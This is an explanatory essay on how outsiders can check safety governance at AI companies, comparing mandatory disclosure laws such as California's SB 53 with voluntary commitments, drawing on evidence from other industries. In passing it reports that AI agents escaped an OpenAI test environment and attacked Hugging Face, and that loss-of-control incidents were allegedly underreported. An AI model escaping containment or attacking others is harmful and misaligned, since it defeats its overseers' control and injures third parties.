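# Checking safety governance at AI companies: required disclosure and voluntary commitments

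## What safety governance is and why outsiders cannot see it

Safety governance is the set of structures, people and procedures by which a company decides whether its AI systems are safe enough to train, use or release. The term is mostly applied to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Laws usually define a frontier developer by training compute and revenue. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It gives developers with less than $500 million in revenue lighter reporting duties, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

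Companies mostly take these decisions alone. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives for managing AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Companies do publish accounts of how they decide, but regulators, investors and reporters cannot easily check whether those accounts are true. One broad approach to this problem is for companies to make public promises and keep them out of concern for their reputation. The other is a law that requires companies to disclose what they do and gives someone the means to check it.

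### The parts, and what shows from outside

A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors must weigh. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI has a two-part structure, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against it in November 2026, names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Legal form is the easiest part of governance for outsiders to see, because a corporation files its founding document with a state. The filing states the directors' formal duties but not how they weigh safety against revenue in practice.

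Outsiders can usually find out who a company's directors are and sometimes which board committee handles safety. Listed companies have to publish more about their boards than privately held ones, but companies keep board minutes, briefing papers and votes private. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each signatory is to designate an independent board committee that receives reports from internal teams and outside auditors, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An outsider could confirm that such a committee exists, but that would not show whether an alarming report reached it or what the committee then did.

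Somebody also has to approve each release, and somebody may have the power to stop one. Either role could fall to the chief executive, a group of senior staff or the board. A company may name the role in a published document, but the public sees only that a model came out. If management overruled an objection, there is normally no public record of it. A long run of releases without a veto could therefore mean that every model passed or that nobody was in a position to refuse.

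The safety framework is the part of safety governance that outsiders know best. It is a company's published document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that under SB 53 a framework has to cover, among other things, how the company reviews risk assessments before deploying a model, uses third parties, secures unreleased model weights (a model's numerical parameters) and responds to safety incidents. A careful reader can judge the design of these procedures, meaning whether they exist and are adequate on paper, but cannot tell from the framework how they operate, meaning whether staff followed them.

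An internal audit team, separate from the people who run the safeguards, checks whether the safeguards work and reports what it finds. The White House accord includes such a team and also expects it to make sure problems are fixed. The team's reports go to management and the board, so outsiders typically know at most that the team exists.

Safety governance also includes the channels through which staff raise concerns. A company can publish its policy on speaking up, but the number of concerns, their content and what happens to them are almost inherently confidential. SB 53 protects employees who take certain concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority, as well as to a manager or certain colleagues, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. Reports to authorities matter because most of what outsiders otherwise know about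 a developer's practices is what the developer chose or had to reveal.

The November lawsuit gives a rough idea of how much outsiders may not see. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27. No court has tested these figures. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the figures are right, someone who had read all of OpenAI's public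 disclosures would have known of about a third of the incidents. California had advantages that such a reader lacks, including an investigative subpoena.

Gaps of this kind may also occur without concealment, because a company cannot report what its monitoring missed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

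### Whether a law requires it, and whether anyone can check it

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required the company to make, such as the pledges AI companies gave the White House in 2023. Mandatory disclosure is information that a law requires a company to publish or give to an authority. Self-attestation is a company's statement, untested by any outsider, that it does what it promised. In independent verification, someone the company does not control tests its statement against evidence.

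Whether a law requires a disclosure is a separate question from whether outsiders can check it, though people often confuse the two. A mandatory statement is not necessarily reliable, because a company can meet a legal duty to disclose with self-attestation alone. A company can also invite an outside auditor when no law requires it to. Both mandatory and voluntary disclosures include some that outsiders can check and some that they cannot.

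| | Outsiders have no regular way to check | An independent party can check |
|---|---|---|
| No law requires it | OpenAI's voluntary public disclosures of incidents involving its agents | An audit by a verifier with credentials under California's SB 813 |
| A law requires it | A developer's statements under SB 53 that it follows its safety framework | Child-safety audits of companion chatbots under California's SB 1119 |

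SB 53 belongs in the lower left because it holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that enforcement therefore has to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the attorney general's suspicions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, but its description fits the statute. Some of the information the law requires also never reaches the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Assembly analysis describes these as confidential summaries.

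California's SB 813, by contrast, creates a class of government-credentialed verifiers but does not require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can still help a company limit its legal liability, which gives developers some incentive to get one. The law in the lower right of the table, SB 1119, concerns child protection rather than frontier safety. It requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

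The columns are less distinct than the rows, because anyone can check that a framework exists and a subpoena can force a company to disclose almost anything. The White House accord is harder to place. Its signatories promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, which would put them in the upper right, but the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Much then depends on whom a company hires, how much they see and whether anyone else learns the result.

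### Four duties a law can impose

"Mandatory" is also too coarse a word, since a law on safety governance can impose at least four different duties.

The duty to publish is the lightest. A company meets it by producing a document on the required subjects.

Under the duty to be truthful, developers face a penalty for false statements. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, their management of that risk or their compliance with their own frameworks. The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is high and includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The law also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, as the Assembly analysis records. A company may also be liable for misleading statements that no law required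 it to make. California sued OpenAI under general unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, alleging among other things that the company had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its testing.

SB 53 requires the companies it covers to follow their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Without such a duty, a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. But each company still writes the framework the state will judge it by, which gives it a reason to promise little and to word its promises vaguely.

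When a company has a duty to meet a minimum standard, someone else sets that standard. California's building code, for example, caps the height of a household step at 7.5 inches, and a builder cannot satisfy the code by publishing his own stair policy and following it.

A law may require a company to publish a safety framework, be truthful about it and follow it, without setting a minimum standard. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing each model for help with cyberattacks and to having senior staff consider the results before release. The tests show that a model can give such help, and senior staff consider the results for an afternoon and then release it. If the company has published its framework and described it truthfully, it has met all three duties.

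SB 53 follows this pattern. Its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut models down fully. In November 2026 Newsom's administration returned to the idea of a minimum standard. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and would require independent testing through training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out that the recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts.

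### "Trust but verify"

Much of the thinking behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Newsom commissioned around the time of the SB 1047 veto. The report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill but offered principles under the motto "trust but verify". Under these principles, policy should draw on developers' expertise and have them disclose what they know, because they know more about their models than anyone else. Others should also be able to validate developers' claims, since developers have a financial interest in them.

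The case for the second half of the motto rests largely on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies publicly cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and that outside assessment could have led to better policy earlier. These histories are strong evidence that companies can know one thing and publish another, but weaker evidence that outside assessment improves policy, because nobody can observe what tobacco or energy policy would have been with independent assessors.

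The report asked companies for more openness in five areas: how they acquire training data, their safety practices, their security practices, their testing before deployment and the effects of their models once in use. For outside testing, it said the public should learn how much time and access the evaluators had, whether the developer paid them and what they were free to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index to show how far the industry had to go. The 14 developers it scored averaged 47% for transparency about risks, 31% for transparency about measures against those risks and 15% for downstream impact. The index relies on reports that developers submit, so even a high score would not guarantee that a company's practice matches what it discloses. The five areas do not include a company's board, its legal form or who can stop a release, so the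 proposals would make safety testing more visible but leave much of the company's power structure as hard to see as before.

It recommended that government make it possible for others to do the checking. Lawmakers should protect whistleblowers, and should consider covering those who report breaches of a company's own safety policy as well as breaches of law. They should give independent researchers a safe harbour (legal protection for good-faith testing), since companies' terms of service often prohibit such work. Government should also run a system for reporting harmful incidents. The thresholds that decide which companies the rules cover should serve a clear purpose, and government should revise them as the technology changes. Where publication would expose trade secrets, a company could give the information to an agency instead.

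Some scholars object that such a programme invites "transparency washing", in which companies disclose a great deal and change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability. They propose making disclosures public, so that journalists, researchers and civil society can use them, and planning in advance how policymakers will act on what they learn. These are sensible steps, but a journalist who has a published framework and no access to the company still has only the company's own account of what it does.

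How much of the "verify" half became law is disputed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach that trusts companies to design and disclose their risk management and empowers government bodies to verify what they claim. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so the paper partly restates an approach that Singer helped design. ARI's complaint that verification is missing is compatible with this description, because a government can have the power to investigate without any routine for doing so. The two sides largely agree that such a routine is lacking. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

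## When disclosure changes conduct: theory and evidence from other industries

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument, now called unraveling, that companies will reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. If it held for AI safety, a legal duty to disclose would add little to what companies disclosed voluntarily. It probably does not hold, for reasons the argument itself makes fairly clear. It is harder to say what a legal duty can add, and most of the evidence comes from restaurants, mines, chemical plants and company accounts.

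### The unraveling argument

Suppose the quality of firms in a market ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stays silent, buyers can only go by the average, so they value each firm's product at 50.

Every firm above 50 loses from this, so those firms disclose. Buyers then know that a silent firm's quality is between 0 and 50, so they value it at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now do better by disclosing, which lowers the silent average to 12.5, and this continues until only a firm of quality 0 has nothing to gain. More generally, if firms below some level t stay silent, buyers value them at t/2, and a firm just below t can gain about t/2 by disclosing. This gain is positive for any t above zero, so some silent firms would always do better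 by disclosing.

If disclosure is costly, the process stops early. If proving quality costs 10, a firm of quality t discloses only if t − 10 is more than buyers would pay a silent firm. Buyers pay silent firms their average quality, so the firm on the margin has t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20. Firms below 20 stay silent, and buyers value them at 10. A law requiring disclosure would therefore add information only about the bottom fifth of firms, but these are presumably the ones the law is for.

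The argument fails if buyers cannot check claims. Every firm then claims 100, so the claims carry no information and buyers again value every firm at 50. A firm of quality 90 cannot show that it is better than the others, so it has less reason to reach that quality. Jin and Leslie note in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 study of restaurants, that voluntary and mandatory disclosure lead to the same outcome as long as firms can prove their quality at no cost.

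Firms' ignorance of their own quality can also prevent full disclosure. Suppose half of all firms, good and bad alike, have never tested their products, and buyers cannot tell which ones. A silent firm may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result. Tested firms stay silent if their quality is below t, where t = (50 + t²/200) / (1 + t/100), which gives about 41. Buyers value every silent firm at about 41 too, so a firm with a terrible test result can pass for an untested firm of ordinary quality.

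AI companies meet few of these conditions. Outsiders cannot easily check most safety claims, and the companies do not always know the facts themselves. OpenAI, for example, says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents. Safety also has no single scale from 0 to 100. A developer may secure its model weights well but test poorly for biological risks, and a reader who sees a good report on security may not notice that the developer has published none on biological risks. Disclosure can also harm a company by giving away trade secrets or supplying evidence for a lawsuit.

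Perhaps the largest difference is who gets hurt. A diner who picks a dirty restaurant risks his own health, whereas an AI catastrophe would fall largely on people who never bought access to a model. Businesses that do buy access pay mainly for what the model can do, so even perfectly informed customers might keep buying from the less safe developer. The argument depends on customers penalizing developers for silence, and that penalty would then be missing.

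Unraveling can also be incomplete in a market where conditions are fairly favorable. *Incomplete Disclosure* examines restaurants that could choose whether to display their official hygiene grades. The best A-grade restaurants tended not to display theirs, apparently because they felt no need to prove anything, while weaker As and stronger Bs displayed their grades to stand out. Not displaying a grade therefore did not reliably indicate poor hygiene, even though inspectors had already graded the restaurants.

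### Publishing what inspectors already found

The best-known success story of mandatory disclosure comes from Los Angeles County. Inspectors there had scored restaurant kitchens for years without showing the public the results. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998. Cities within the county adopted it on different dates, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to post their grades with restaurants that could choose whether to.

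Jin and Leslie found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score; afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. The hospital result matters because inspectors might have started to grade more leniently once a grade could hurt a business, which would raise scores without reducing illness. Where posting was still optional, the cards worked almost as well, as the unraveling argument predicts, but Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in those places may have expected posting to become mandatory soon.

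The hospital result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. Jin and Leslie had compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and with changes in other digestive illnesses. But a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the grade cards, and cases then dropped across the region. When Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. When they added a term missing from the original statistical model, the estimated effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

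In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion but concede that the fall is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but it would be a little surprising if counties without grade cards benefited about as much as Los Angeles.

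Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still fair evidence that diners responded to the grades. It is less certain that kitchens became cleaner, because lenient grading is harder to rule out without the hospital data. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% initially to 83% by 2003, which could reflect either cleaner kitchens or lenient grading. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which draws on over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, concluded that inspectors in New York differed too much for the grades to be reliable.

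How officials present a grade also seems to matter. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports on a collaboration with San Francisco and the review site Yelp that put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive another.

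A study of mines gives somewhat stronger evidence that publication can change conduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in them. The records were already on a government website, so the law made them more prominent but added no new information. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners file with the commission to mines whose owners do not. Inspectors' citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the affected mines relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that managers accepted this loss to improve safety and did not only improve their paperwork. Share prices and mutual fund holdings responded to the reports, so investors had probably begun to pay attention.

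Managers may have begun to pay attention too. *Disclosure* (2026), from a securities lawyers' blog, concedes that almost nobody reads most corporate disclosures, but relays an argument from research on mutual funds that preparing them strengthens a company's internal governance. On this view, a developer that has to write down every three months how it assessed a risk may assess the risk more carefully, even if nobody reads the document. This effect is plausible and would take little effort to obtain, but it is likely to be weakest in companies whose leaders see the document as a formality.

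Both cases apply only partly to AI, because inspectors had checked the businesses before anything was published. County inspectors scored the restaurant kitchens and federal inspectors cited the mines for violations, in each case under industry-wide rules. Los Angeles needed about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003 to produce its grades. A law that requires AI companies to publish their own accounts of their safety procedures provides disclosure without that independent inspection.

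### Promises that nobody checked

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association responded with principles and codes of practice that every member had to adopt. According to Nash, writing for the US National Academies, trade associations have taken on this role only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

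The codes prescribed over 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. A company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but decided for itself how large the reduction should be. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so over the codes. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, their 2000 study of the programme.

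King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. One was that peer pressure and shared know-how might improve members' conduct without any penalties. The other was that companies might join for the reputation and then do less than before, since outsiders would find it hard to tell them from the rest. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

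Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is fragile, because it lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study more firmly supports the conclusion that there was no sign of a benefit.

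Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher result using a method meant to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They predicted membership partly from whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4% a year. One possible reason, suggested by King and Lenox, is that membership works as a kind of insurance, since a company that has an accident can point to the code and say it followed accepted practice.

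Some statistical evidence suggests that plants in the programme had fewer accidents, though the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the method. A company would have its own reasons to prevent accidents, because an explosion can destroy its plant and injure its workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

AI safety frameworks are similar in that companies also write them and mostly assess them for themselves. But a frontier AI developer is less likely to escape notice, because journalists have only a few such companies to scrutinise. The chemical association had about 180 members, many of them unknown to the public. On the other hand, researchers could discover what chemical companies did because the government already collected emissions data from every sizeable plant. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible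 in many industries, and AI is currently one of them.

### What an outside check adds

American accounting law allows a nearly direct comparison of self-attestation with independent verification. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a listed company to assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Congress later permanently exempted smaller companies from section 404(b), so thousands of them assess their own controls without an auditor's attestation.

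Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated what this exemption saved and cost from 2007 to 2014. They used the characteristics of exempt companies to predict which ones had weak controls but did not report them. They put the savings in audit fees at $388 million. They put the costs at $719 million in lower future earnings, because companies left the weaknesses unrepaired, and $935 million in declines in market value that were delayed because investors did not know about the weaknesses. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they rest on a prediction of who was misreporting, and small companies differ from large ones in other ways. The estimated losses exceed the savings, as one would expect if managers are slow to find fault with themselves.

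This is probably the most useful precedent for checks on AI safety procedures, since internal controls are also procedures rather than outcomes. But auditors of internal controls have established standards, and false accounts are often discovered when a company has to restate them. Auditors of safety frameworks have no such standards, and a bad decision to release a model may leave no visible evidence for years.

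Outside checks do not always help. From 2005, the trade association behind Responsible Care phased in compulsory certification by independent auditors. In a preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in emissions from the change. One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, such as a company's process for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and certification did not require any particular level of emissions. An audit confirming that an AI company had a safety committee and a testing schedule would likewise certify its processes without requiring any particular level of safety.

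The result does not show that certification is ineffective in general. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues report that the two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry, where plant operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute this to the small number of companies, the limited competition between them and the presence of a regulator that could step in. AI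 also has few companies, but they compete more, and the usual sanction in SB 53 is a fine of up to $1 million, which is much milder than a shutdown.

King has since generalised the point in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business). He writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they need clear, impartial evaluation of compliance.

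### When reported numbers improve and conduct does not

Much of the evidence on chemical plants comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US register. Since 1987, factories that handle more than a certain quantity of listed toxic chemicals have had to report their yearly releases to it. The reporting law set no limits on emissions, yet the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, according to King and Lenox's figures. Supporters of disclosure often cite such declines as proof that publicity alone can clean up an industry.

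Some of the reported improvement may not be real. The law lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report a lower figure by changing its estimation method, even if it emits as much as before. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always fall when plants reported large reductions. They also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural collections of figures in which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that some plants had reported inaccurately. These tests require independent measurements or at least a large volume of data, and neither exists for the safety practices of AI companies.

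Food labels have a similar weakness. According to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, random sampling by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1994 found that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry labels, then stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors can sue each other, as the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over pomegranate claims, but consumers have no right to sue under federal law.

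A company can also report accurately and still defeat the purpose of disclosure. After US law made sesame an allergen that must be declared, producers reported it as an ingredient more often, because listing it was less risky than leaving it out. Ho and colleagues cite a study which concluded that publishing heart surgery results had made patients worse off overall, because hospitals changed whom they operated on. Leslie himself warned in a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that health insurers, if graded, might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if its criteria were not the ideal ones for them. An AI company could similarly set the threshold for a "dangerous" capability where its next model is unlikely to reach it, or stop running a test whose results it would have to publish.

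### What disclosure needs in order to work

In a study of 18 disclosure policies, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe disclosure as successful when the information changes what its users do, and their response leads the disclosing companies to change in the way the policy intended. This requires that somebody can act on the information, that the data are comparable between companies, and that false or missing reports have consequences. The restaurant grades came close to meeting all three conditions, but most disclosure laws do not.

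Shen and colleagues identify three gaps where disclosure laws tend to fail. They study laws on AI training data, chiefly California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data behind their generative systems. One of the three, the specification gap, lies between a law's aim and the information it requires. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs to be able to look it up, but AB 2013 only requires the developer to state whether the data include any copyrighted material, and for a large model they nearly always do. A law on safety governance can fail in the same way if it is meant to show whether staff followed the company's safety framework but only requires the company to publish the framework.

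The enforcement gap concerns whether companies comply and whether their statements are true. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest report can cost more than that because it may give evidence to people who want to sue over copyright or privacy. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. A developer that has lost control of an agent could make the same calculation, though SB 53's higher fines make breaking the law less attractive.

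AB 2013 lets each developer report in whatever form it chooses, which makes the reports harder to compare. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website for all reports. This problem is less serious for safety frameworks than it was for restaurants because there are few companies. Nobody could read 20,000 kitchen reports, but a diligent specialist can read and compare a dozen frameworks in a week or two, even if their formats differ.

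The third gap is in impact, because even accurate information may change nothing. American home buyers receive some 50 disclosure forms with a federal loan, which do not protect them from predatory lenders because few people can absorb them. Readers also need an alternative. If every developer trains on nearly everything it can find on the internet, a customer who dislikes the practice has no other developer to choose. Ho and colleagues cite similar disappointments elsewhere, noting that report cards had only a minimal effect in leading patients to choose better nursing homes, and that the effect of schools' grades on house prices faded over time.

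The argument of Shen and colleagues applies only partly to safety. They stress that nobody can reconstruct a training set by questioning the finished model. Dangerous capabilities are easier to check, since an outsider with access to a model can test for them directly. Questions about governance, such as who approved a release and what objections they heard, are at least as hard to answer as questions about data. An outsider would need access to both the company's records and people's memories, because the answers exist nowhere else.

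Ordinary consumers are unlikely to be the users who make AI safety disclosure work. Shen and colleagues recommend aiming training-data disclosures at journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for others, and that advice seems right for safety as well. Regulators, investors and large business customers could also act on what they read. The sanction therefore matters more than it did in Los Angeles, where diners could punish a restaurant by eating elsewhere. Still, disclosure could be written off too quickly. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that the current backlash against disclosure rules rests at least partly on misconceptions about their functions, costs and benefits. The mine-safety result shows that even a modest rule can have a measurable effect when inspectors vouch for the data.

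Better study design cannot fully overcome the difficulty of measuring whether disclosure reduces rare and severe harms. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note that a small number of outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospitalisations for food poisoning. Sound statistical methods therefore cannot detect even a large effect of restaurant grades in a county with over 20,000 restaurants. There are only a handful of AI companies, and the catastrophes at issue may never have happened before, so nobody will be able to show by counting disasters that a disclosure law has prevented any.

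The practical alternative is to count more frequent events that may lead to disaster, as mine inspectors do with safety violations. For AI, these could include agents leaving their test environment, staff skipping required tests and management overruling objections. Relying on these counts means assuming that small and large failures have the same causes, which is reasonable but unproven. The counts can also mislead, as emissions data may have misled King and Lenox, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that does not.

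## Voluntary commitments and what companies did about them

Governments asked AI companies for promises before passing laws, largely because promises are quicker to obtain. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. California enacted SB 53 more than two years later. In its fact sheet on the agreement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden administration also announced plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, so it was not offering the promises as a substitute for law.

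Voluntary commitments also leave companies room to experiment, which is useful when nobody yet knows the best procedure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of keeping a promise and can pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. A law written in 2023 might have required a test that was useless by 2025, and companies would have gone on running it. Even Gallagher, a critic, accepts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, because conventional regulation could not keep pace.

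Companies in different countries can sign the same voluntary commitments, while no single legislature could easily regulate them all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seven of them, including Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China, had not joined the White House commitments.

Perhaps the best argument for pledges is that legislators later borrowed from them. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. Companies had begun writing such frameworks before any of these rules existed. But companies can easily neglect a promise that carries no penalty, as the chemical industry's codes suggest, so the case for pledges depends on what companies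 did after signing.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the first seven companies in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, which gave 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the items. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

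The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
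| Protecting unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The table has two figures for model weights because the study is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed results average 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. On either count, the researchers found no public evidence of how most signatories protected their weights.

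A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. They used only what companies had chosen to publish and ignored leaks and press reports, but only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well and not say how, since a detailed description could help a thief. However, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

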